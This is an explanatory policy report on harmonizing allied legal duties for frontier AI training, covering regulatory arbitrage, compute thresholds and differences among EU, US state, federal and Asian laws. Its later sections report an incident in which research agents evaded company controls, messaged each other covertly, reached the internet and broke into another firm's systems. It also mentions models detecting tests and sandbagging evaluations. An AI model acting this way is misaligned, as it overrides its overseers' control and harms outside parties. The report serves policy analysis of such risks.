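# Allied Harmonization of Frontier AI Training Requirements

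## The problem that a common standard is meant to solve

Allied harmonization of frontier AI training requirements is a proposal for a group of friendly countries to place the same legal duties, at the same time, on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A training requirement is a legal duty that applies while a developer is still building a model, before any release. Such duties cost money and slow the work down, so if a country imposes them alone, its developers may lose ground to foreign rivals, or the work may move abroad, where the duties do not apply. The countries would act together in the hope that the burden then falls on every developer in the group alike.

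### Training a frontier model, and overseeing it

A training run is the long computation through which a model acquires its abilities from data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the process. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs and penalises others. The developer alternates between refining and testing until the model meets its specifications. Building a leading system from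 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Laws usually measure the size of a run in FLOP, a count of individual arithmetic operations.

Overseeing a training run means examining it while it is still under way. Overseers check the training signals, the rewards and penalties, because a reward for passing a test also rewards a model that has found a way to cheat on it. They also test saved copies of the unfinished model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Outside auditors review the developer's work, and outside red teams attack the system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, that red teams with little access or money often miss faults, and that evidence on how well such practices reduce risk remains limited.

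Oversight cost is whatever all this adds to the cost of building the model. Reviewers need salaries, and each test of an intermediate version uses chips that could otherwise be used for training. If the run has to wait for the result, the schedule slips. The available estimates fit frontier training badly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites figures for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or up to 17 percent of development costs. For a $100 million training run, €400,000 is well under one percent of the cost, while 17 percent is $17 million. Both figures are for complying with the Act as a whole, and neither is an estimate of what it would cost to pause a frontier training run for testing.

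Time may matter more than money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is sceptical of most industry complaints about regulation, mentions that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. That assessment covered a product rather than a training run, but it gives a rough idea of how long a regulatory delay can be. Six months is most of a doubling even at the rate Bengio and colleagues cite, at which the complexity of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

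### Four ways around a rule

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how work is done so that a stricter rule does not apply. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, treat it as a move in a game. A government regulates, and companies comply, evade or withdraw. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule beyond its borders. For frontier training, it helps to distinguish four kinds of arbitrage, because a law that stops one may not stop another.

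A developer can move its training to another country to avoid strict rules. Google did something similar with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and offering the service to readers in Europe. Because the copying happened outside Europe, Google arguably escaped European copyright liability. Lancieri and colleagues, like Yew and colleagues, see the same incentive for AI developers, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU.

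A company can avoid a country's strict rules by moving to a country with looser ones. Ireland has long offered technology firms low taxes and light regulation inside the EU. The firms brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland a reason to make its terms even more favourable, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands began to match them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, raises the concern that the UK's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight".

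A developer can withhold its product from a market. In September 2026 Apple launched its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, but kept it off iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots have also launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. These cases illustrate withholding, but they are not about training. Apple's dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open themselves to competitors, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a Governance AI study which found that 11 percent of advanced language-model releases reached Europe later than the United States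 or not at all, and attributed this to data protection rules. Lancieri and colleagues class withdrawal separately from evasion because the company gives up its customers. This section includes it because the developer can still build the model and sell it everywhere else.

A developer can also stay just under a legal threshold. Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of its 2001 mini-cruiser so that the vehicle counted as a light truck, which had to meet easier environmental rules than a passenger car. For AI, the threshold is usually an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP. The EU attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵, while California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ and keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Yew and colleagues describe two ways a developer might stay under such a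 threshold. It could train a large model, distil it by training a smaller model on its outputs, and release only the smaller one. It could also spread the training over so many devices that the total becomes hard to count. A third way would be to rely on computing power that the model uses while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the recent gains in capability have come from this kind of computing.

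It is less clear how often any of this happens. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In March 2026, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* gave a similar warning for the opposite purpose, to argue that governments should coordinate. But Lancieri and colleagues call evasion relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because the firms know that governments can extend their rules abroad. Yew and colleagues, who set out to catalogue ways around the AI Act, found little documentation of companies using them, although much of the Act was not yet in effect when they looked. Companies can still influence regulation by threatening to leave. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing a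 2024 bill on AI safeguards.

### Rules that follow the training and rules that follow the sale

Whether a developer can avoid a country's law by moving depends on what brings the developer under that law. A place-of-training rule applies to training runs on the country's territory, even if the model is released elsewhere, while a place-of-sale rule applies to any model a developer offers in the country, regardless of where it was trained. The EU's AI Act is mainly a place-of-sale rule. It covers models that providers place on the EU market and systems whose outputs people use there, even if the provider is based outside the EU.

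| The developer's move | Under a place-of-training rule | Under a place-of-sale rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the training abroad | Escapes the duty | Still bound if it sells in the country |
| Moves the company abroad | Still bound if the training stays behind | Still bound if it sells in the country |
| Withholds the product | Still bound | Escapes the duty |
| Stays under the threshold | Escapes the duty | Escapes the duty |

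A rule based on where a model is trained is weaker than it looks. Lancieri and colleagues argue that evasion is hard for companies that depend on large, fixed assets, since a state can seize them, and data centers are such assets. But some developers rent their computing power and can rent it elsewhere for the next training run. A single run can also span several sites. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the commentary newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a developer that needs two gigawatts of electricity at each of five sites instead of ten gigawatts at one. If those sites are in different countries, lawmakers have to decide how much of a run must happen in their country before their rule covers it.

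A place-of-sale rule is stronger when the market it covers is larger. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments can regulate AI models in use, points out that a national regulator has direct authority only over the companies and users inside its territory. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Exclusion is a serious threat to a developer that earns a great deal in the market, but much less of one in a country with few customers, so the worry about Britain's size has some merit.

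Some models are never sold. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses this incident as a test case for the AI Act and argues that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. If that reading is wrong, a law that applies only when a model is sold would miss the very models that a training requirement is meant to cover. The AI Act also has a smaller gap concerning copyright. It requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but whether that law covers training outside the EU is an open question, so companies may still benefit from moving training abroad where this one duty is concerned.

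A country can apply both kinds of rule at once, and to avoid them a developer would have to train elsewhere and also give up the market. When several countries do this with different requirements, the same training run is subject to all of their laws. Lancieri and colleagues write that a company then has to work out what each law demands, pay to adapt its product to each, and give up economies of scale by running regional versions.

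### Ways of joining national rules together

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in Britain, its data center in Canada and most of its customers in Japan. Each country has a hypothetical law on the oversight of training, and all three laws apply to the developer. One training run then has to satisfy three sets of tests, perhaps at three different points in the training.

Harmonization means making the rules of several countries the same, or setting a common minimum. Britain, Canada and Japan might agree that an outside team must test a model halfway through pre-training and again at the end. If they agreed only on a minimum, Japan could add a test of its own. Under either arrangement, a developer could no longer avoid the agreed tests by moving its data center from Canada to Britain. The model might still have to go through the same test three times, because a shared rule does not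 oblige one government to accept the results of another government's testers.

Mutual recognition avoids repeat testing by having each country accept another's test or certificate in place of its own. For example, a Japanese regulator would accept a Canadian test report instead of ordering a second test. United Nations University recommends mutual recognition of core safety standards. It also recommends "governance passports", which are auditable records of a model's training, testing and monitoring that developers would have to keep as a condition of market access.

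Equivalence is a finding that another country's different rules achieve the same result. Suppose Canada has no halfway test and instead stations inspectors at the data center to watch the training signals from start to finish. Britain could study that arrangement, judge it as good as its own tests and excuse the developer from them, and neither country would have to change its law.

A club standard is a common requirement whose adopters get benefits that outsiders don't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests access to the latest generation of advanced AI chips as a powerful benefit. Our developer could then buy those chips for its Canadian data center because it has submitted to oversight, while a rival in a fourth country that stayed out could not. This benefit may not be enough to bring countries in, since outsiders may also enjoy the safety that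 members' compliance provides. Members of a club can also harmonize their rules and recognize one another's tests, so the four terms often describe parts of one agreement.

### The case for acting together and the case against

Bengio and colleagues begin their case for coordination by noting that AI systems developed in one jurisdiction are used in others, so harm may occur far from where the training took place. In the example, Japan has most of the users but no authority over the data center in Canada. Without strong coordination, they argue, countries find it harder to deal with such harm and with firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. They add that some governments have much less capacity to regulate than others, and that incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. If Britain, Canada and Japan impose the same duty together, no developer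 in those countries carries it alone, and a company that withholds its product to escape the duty has to give up three markets instead of one.

The same report also lists drawbacks of coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, because a British government that has signed up to a common minimum cannot go below it even if its voters change their minds. Negotiations among countries with different priorities and values can drag on. Governments lose some freedom to fit rules to their own economies, cultures and institutions. They also experiment less, which matters more than usual here because there is so little evidence about which kinds of oversight work. If all three countries adopt the same halfway test and it is poor, they will all miss the same dangers and have no other method to compare it with.

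Bengio and colleagues make no recommendation and say that determining whether, where and in what form countries need to coordinate is an ongoing challenge. Lancieri and colleagues think the United States and European countries may harmonize some of their rules, partly to make isolation more damaging for adversaries such as China, but they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation rather than a broad common system. They think governments would agree to such a system only if they first agreed that AI threatens mankind seriously enough to justify safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

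## Finding the gaps between allied rules

There is a gap between two countries' rules when one country regulates a training run and the other doesn't, or does so more lightly. To find such gaps, an official can note the same five things about every law: which models it covers, what the developer has to do during training or internal use, whether anyone outside the company checks the work, what the penalties are for a breach, and how far it applies abroad.

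*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies many of the gaps between US and EU rules. It compares nine frameworks up to June 2026, including six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a set of voluntary company commitments. Under all nine, a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess the model's dangers and reduce them. The frameworks differ in which models, risks and harms they cover, and the EU covers more than any US state.

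The table covers nine jurisdictions. The rows for the EU, California, New York and the US government cover developments through late 2026, the Illinois row through June 2026, and the rows for the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada through early 2026. A dash marks a point that CSIS's account of the Illinois law doesn't cover.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Duties during training or internal use | Outside check | Penalty | Reach |
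|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model; Code signatories also test during development | Optional in the Act; expected in the Code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models placed on the EU market |
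| California: SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of internal-use risk; report incidents | Optional, but the developer discloses its use | Up to $1 million | Definitions do not mention where training happens |
| New York: RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Same as California | Much the same, plus a filing before development | Optional, but the developer discloses its use | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
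| Illinois: SB 315 (approved by June 2026) | — | Safety framework, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | Mandatory third-party evaluation | — | — |
| US government: Executive Order 14409 and White House Accord | Order: a classified cyber threshold; Accord: signatories' frontier models | Accord: monitor capabilities and alignment during training | Order: voluntary government access; Accord: outside auditor | None | Companies that volunteer |
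| UK | No statute | None | AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None | None |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | No compute threshold | General duty to cooperate with government policy | Government may investigate and advise | None | No express rule |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks across the model's life; monitor incidents | Developer reports results to the ministry | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period | Conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market |
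| Canada | No statute; voluntary code of 2023 | Code asks for risk assessment and testing | Voluntary | None | Signatories |

### What developers must do before release

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. CSIS notes that these duties are broadly worded and that the details are in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies sign voluntarily.

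The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer than anything else in the table to prescribing how a company oversees a training run. It asks signatories to run light evaluations at trigger points during development, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute, but lets each developer choose its own. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, though according to CSIS a developer can do without one if its model resembles a model already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful how far the Commission could intervene during a run.

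California regulates through disclosure. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the model evading oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

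Under SB 53, developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a basic transparency report when they release a model and must report critical incidents, even if their revenue is below $500 million. CSIS wrongly describes the law as covering only developers with revenue of at least that amount. It also gives the start date as January 2027, but the law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to a summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, or one percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

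New York borrowed most of California's text. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's text of the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in three relevant ways. New York's new AI office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-risk summaries. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, so it combines a place-of-training rule with a place-of-sale rule. A large developer also may not develop a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

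That last provision is the only one in the table that sets a condition for starting to train in a particular place. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It is a registration, and nobody has to approve the run. But the office may require further information, so it could in principle use the form to ask how a developer supervises training.

The duty to report incidents can apply during training in both states. Their shared definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The rest of the definition mostly requires death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage,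 from one incident. A break-in at another company that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, might not count unless the model had also deceived its developer.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. CSIS reports that the EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. Both state laws let a developer meet the reporting duty by complying with a federal rule that the state has found substantially equivalent or stricter. These provisions already write the equivalence described in the first section into law, but only for federal rules, so a report to the European Commission would not satisfy either state.

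Illinois goes furthest on third-party evaluation. CSIS lists the state's SB 315 as recently approved and says it makes such evaluation a firm obligation, which California, New York and the AI Act do not.

### The federal position in December 2026

The US government has no binding duty of this kind. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, even for development. It does cover models still under development, since a developer can ask the government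 whether such a model qualifies.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent board committee oversees all three. The Accord mentions training more directly than the state laws do, but it does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

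The accord also leaves out important companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing but did not sign, and that the one-page text is not legally enforceable but says its measures might later become law.

Congress may tighten or loosen these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That version would also have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on frontier developers. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state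 laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Her revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which happens inside companies before any sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). For now, an ally that wants a binding American counterpart to its own rules must look to state laws, which Congress could still override.

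### The other allies, and what is missing everywhere

Of the four remaining countries, only South Korea has a binding duty tied to training compute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

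Very little of this law prescribes how anyone oversees training. None of the binding duties described above requires a developer to pause a run at a set point for a test, or to let an inspector see the training signals. California and New York require a company to follow a framework that it writes itself. A developer that promises a thorough test halfway through pre-training can therefore break the law by skipping it, but it would be hard to prove a violation by one that promised only to "review progress regularly."

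The largest gap is one the allies share. The present laws of Britain, California and South Korea all let a developer run a training process from start to finish without an outsider looking at it. Making those laws identical would not change this, so a common training requirement would mostly have to be new law.

### A model between two thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold and three-tenths of California's. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the California total, but the developer would have to add more than 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over twice the compute of the original run, before SB 53 applied.

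If the developer sells the model in the EU, the AI Act applies wherever the training took place. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it. If the developer has signed the Code, it should also have tested the model during training, at points it chose. California, New York and South Korea impose no requirements because the run is too small.

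Now suppose the developer sells the same model only in the United States and Asia. The AI Act's duties on model developers no longer apply, even if the data center is in France, because they depend on placing the model on the EU market. (If another company builds the model into a product whose outputs people use in the EU, some of the Act's separate rules for AI systems may apply.) The training run is still below the American and Korean thresholds. The developer has therefore escaped the oversight duties by choosing its customers, without changing the model or how it was trained.

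A model that never leaves the company may fall outside both the AI Act and the state laws in California and New York. The AI Act has the lower threshold, but its Recital 97 suggests that a model does not count as placed on the market if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Andrš, whose reading of the Hugging Face incident appeared in the first section, warns companies not to rely on this too readily. A research model that helps write the code of a commercial model, for instance, might be essential to a product. California and New York explicitly cover internal use, but their laws begin at 10²⁶, a threshold the model doesn't reach.

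If a developer above the revenue threshold trained a model with ten times as much compute, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, California would require its framework and regular summaries of internal risk even if the developer never released the model. California would require a transparency report only when the model was released.

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ in May 2026, and three above 10²⁶. The count of three is probably too low, because those models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from the first seven months of 2025, and developers often do not publish the compute used for newer ones. But even if several more models exceed 10²⁶, many capable models are subject to European duties but not Californian ones.

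### Whether companies move to escape regulation

A gap between allied rules matters less if companies don't exploit it. Economists have studied whether companies exploit such gaps longest for pollution, where the pollution-haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting industries toward countries with laxer ones.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Amendments to the Clean Air Act burdened some of these firms much more than others, so she could compare changes in their foreign business while controlling for each firm's characteristics and the trends in its industry. The regulation led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, a real but limited shift. The heavily regulated firms did not expand disproportionately in developing countries,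 which one would expect if they were simply looking for the weakest rules.

Trade data point the same way. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the effect amounted to about a tenth of the total growth in trade. These figures cannot show whether a particular factory moved, since net imports would also rise if domestic firms shrank while foreign rivals grew. That would be nearly as bad for a government worried about losing ground to competitors.

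Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) help to explain why the effects are usually modest. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, they found that pollution control was a small part of most industries' costs and that the industries where it cost the most were also the hardest to move.

Developers that rent their computing power can relocate more easily than factories can, and delay may matter more to them than money, as the first section noted. Pollution studies measure neither of these factors, so for AI they support little more than a guess that some relocation would occur at the margin.

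AI developers have used foreign data centers to get around a rule in one documented case. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers responded by renting computing power on such chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address the loophole, Lau and colleagues report. The case shows that AI developers can readily use computing power across a border. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to oversight, because the export rule denied them the chips altogether, which gave them a much stronger reason to go abroad than a training requirement that would only make a run slower and more expensive.

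Most of the evidence on safety rules is still prediction. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned at a December panel that inconsistent state laws could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure doesn't measure what oversight costs a frontier developer. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

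Companies have had more visible success in changing rules than in escaping them. CSIS recounts that New York's legislators removed a third-party evaluation duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final New York law also dropped whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. These bargains took place within the two states, and it is hard to know how much the possibility of companies leaving contributed to them. Counting relocations would miss any such effect.

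### Whether large markets export their rules

Some argue that allies need not coordinate much because a large market can spread its rules by itself. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to meet EU standards, and if one product line is cheaper to run than two, it applies those standards everywhere. Other governments may later copy the rules, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply and want their competitors to do the same.

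Bradford's argument depends on whether a company can divide its business between markets. A developer can easily offer a finished AI product in some markets and not others, as the services withheld from Europe in the first section show, but it cannot divide a training run by market. If the EU required a test halfway through pre-training, customers everywhere would get a model that had passed it. For any model that its developer means to sell in Europe, a European training rule ought therefore to have effects outside Europe more readily than most rules.

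It would not extend to a model withheld from Europe or one kept inside the company, the two cases in the example above that had no clear duties.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities between today's frameworks and concludes that they evolved together. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a compute threshold before the EU had settled its own rules, and it became a reference point for the state bills and the EU's negotiators. The same few companies lobbied everywhere, and some experts worked in several places. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code.

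This is a good argument against the claim that American legislators copied the EU. It does not settle whether companies apply European procedures to all their models, which they could do without any legislator copying anything. Copying has clearly happened at least once within the United States, where New York replaced its own text with definitions that match California's nearly word for word. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline, so even deliberate copying left a gap between the two states' laws.

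Illinois may be a better test case. Confining an outside evaluation of a model to one state is as hard as confining a training test to one continent. If developers accept the evaluation and keep selling in Illinois, a fairly small market will have changed how they treat the models they sell everywhere. If they withdraw, or persuade Congress to override the law, the case for joint action will be stronger.

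### Which gaps to close first

Governments do not have to close every gap, and closing one takes years of negotiation. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose, assessing nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate: cross-border harm, the risk of regulatory arbitrage, differences in governments' capacity to regulate, and the need for national systems to work together.

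The study finds strong benefits from international action on overseeing companies that provide computing power, labelling AI-generated content, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management protocols. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, tracking the sources of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias. A training requirement would draw mainly on evaluations and risk management, and would use oversight of computing providers to find out who is training what, so the study supports making it one of the first rules to harmonize.

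This support is weaker than it looks, however, because the two publications are not independent. The four factors are the same reasons for coordination that Bengio and colleagues gave in the first section, and Stephen Clare worked on both publications. The study also covers reasons to cooperate, not how often developers exploit a gap. There is still little evidence of how often they do so in frontier training, partly because no country has yet imposed a training requirement strict enough to be worth avoiding.

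## Writing a training requirement that several countries can adopt

A shared training requirement would mostly be new law, so its drafters must decide when the duty begins, which models it covers, what a developer must do and who checks the work. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 is relevant to all four choices, especially the first.

### Why the duty has to begin before release

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, got around the company's controls during these runs. They left one another messages on a shared server and found a way onto the internet. In July, OpenAI tested one of the models on a set of hacking tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents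 that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after one of its security alerts flagged suspicious activity on July 19.

A law that applies only to models on sale could miss the model that did most of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, covers externally deployed models but internal ones only "in some cases". Yet the trouble was visible during training. When OpenAI looked back at a run that had contributed to the model, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the company's infrastructure had both become more common as training went on. An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June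 27, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

A duty that covered only "training" would still be too narrow. The break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI's monitoring software covered many of its training runs but not these tests. OpenAI believes its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Internal use also carries risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways its pre-release tests had not captured, and that the company paused employees' access. The duty should therefore run from the start of training until release and cover testing and internal use.

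Some people would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises their argument that this lets developers experiment without licences or extensive technical standards, but adds that rules on use can be just as onerous. Such rules would have done little about the July accident, because the only user was the developer. That accident is known largely from the company's own account and would be a narrow basis for a law in several countries, but it was not the only one. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that another internal model briefly got online in September, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

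### Which models the duty covers

A great practical advantage of a trigger based on training compute is that developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and so whether the duty applies. The weakness is that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would then take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the first developer to reach the capability but miss those that reached it later with less compute. Governments could halve the threshold each year, but the duty would then fall on smaller and smaller companies.

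A threshold on the cost of a single run erodes for the same reason, because a run that needs half the chips costs about half as much. Total yearly spending on AI research would probably hold up better, since a developer can put what it saves on one run into the next, but accountants in several countries would have to agree on which expenses count. Revenue is easier to audit, and a revenue threshold spares small firms, as those in California and New York do. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with rich investors and no product has none.

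Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers are worried about. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. After the July incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added a requirement for monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes thresholds for the point at which AI systems that automate AI research pose severe risks.

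Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. Its score on a capability test also depends on how hard the testers try and, if the model deliberately underperforms, on whether they notice.

Companies also need to know the threshold in advance. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that the threshold for government action should be as clear as possible, since officials can abuse a vague one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where officials have for decades published simple limits, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping their assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, backed by secret tests. An allied agreement could use compute as that screen. A developer that crossed a fairly low threshold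 would have to notify its government and begin testing, and the results would determine whether it faced heavier duties.

### Method, process or result

A requirement such as "run this hacking test every time training compute doubles" specifies a method. Inspectors can check it easily, but it goes out of date once models outgrow the test. A requirement such as "write down how you will contain the model, and do it" specifies a process. It suits companies with different equipment, but a company can comply by faithfully following a bad procedure. A requirement such as "no model in training may reach the internet without permission" specifies a result and leaves the engineering to the developer, but inspectors may learn of a failure only after it has caused harm.

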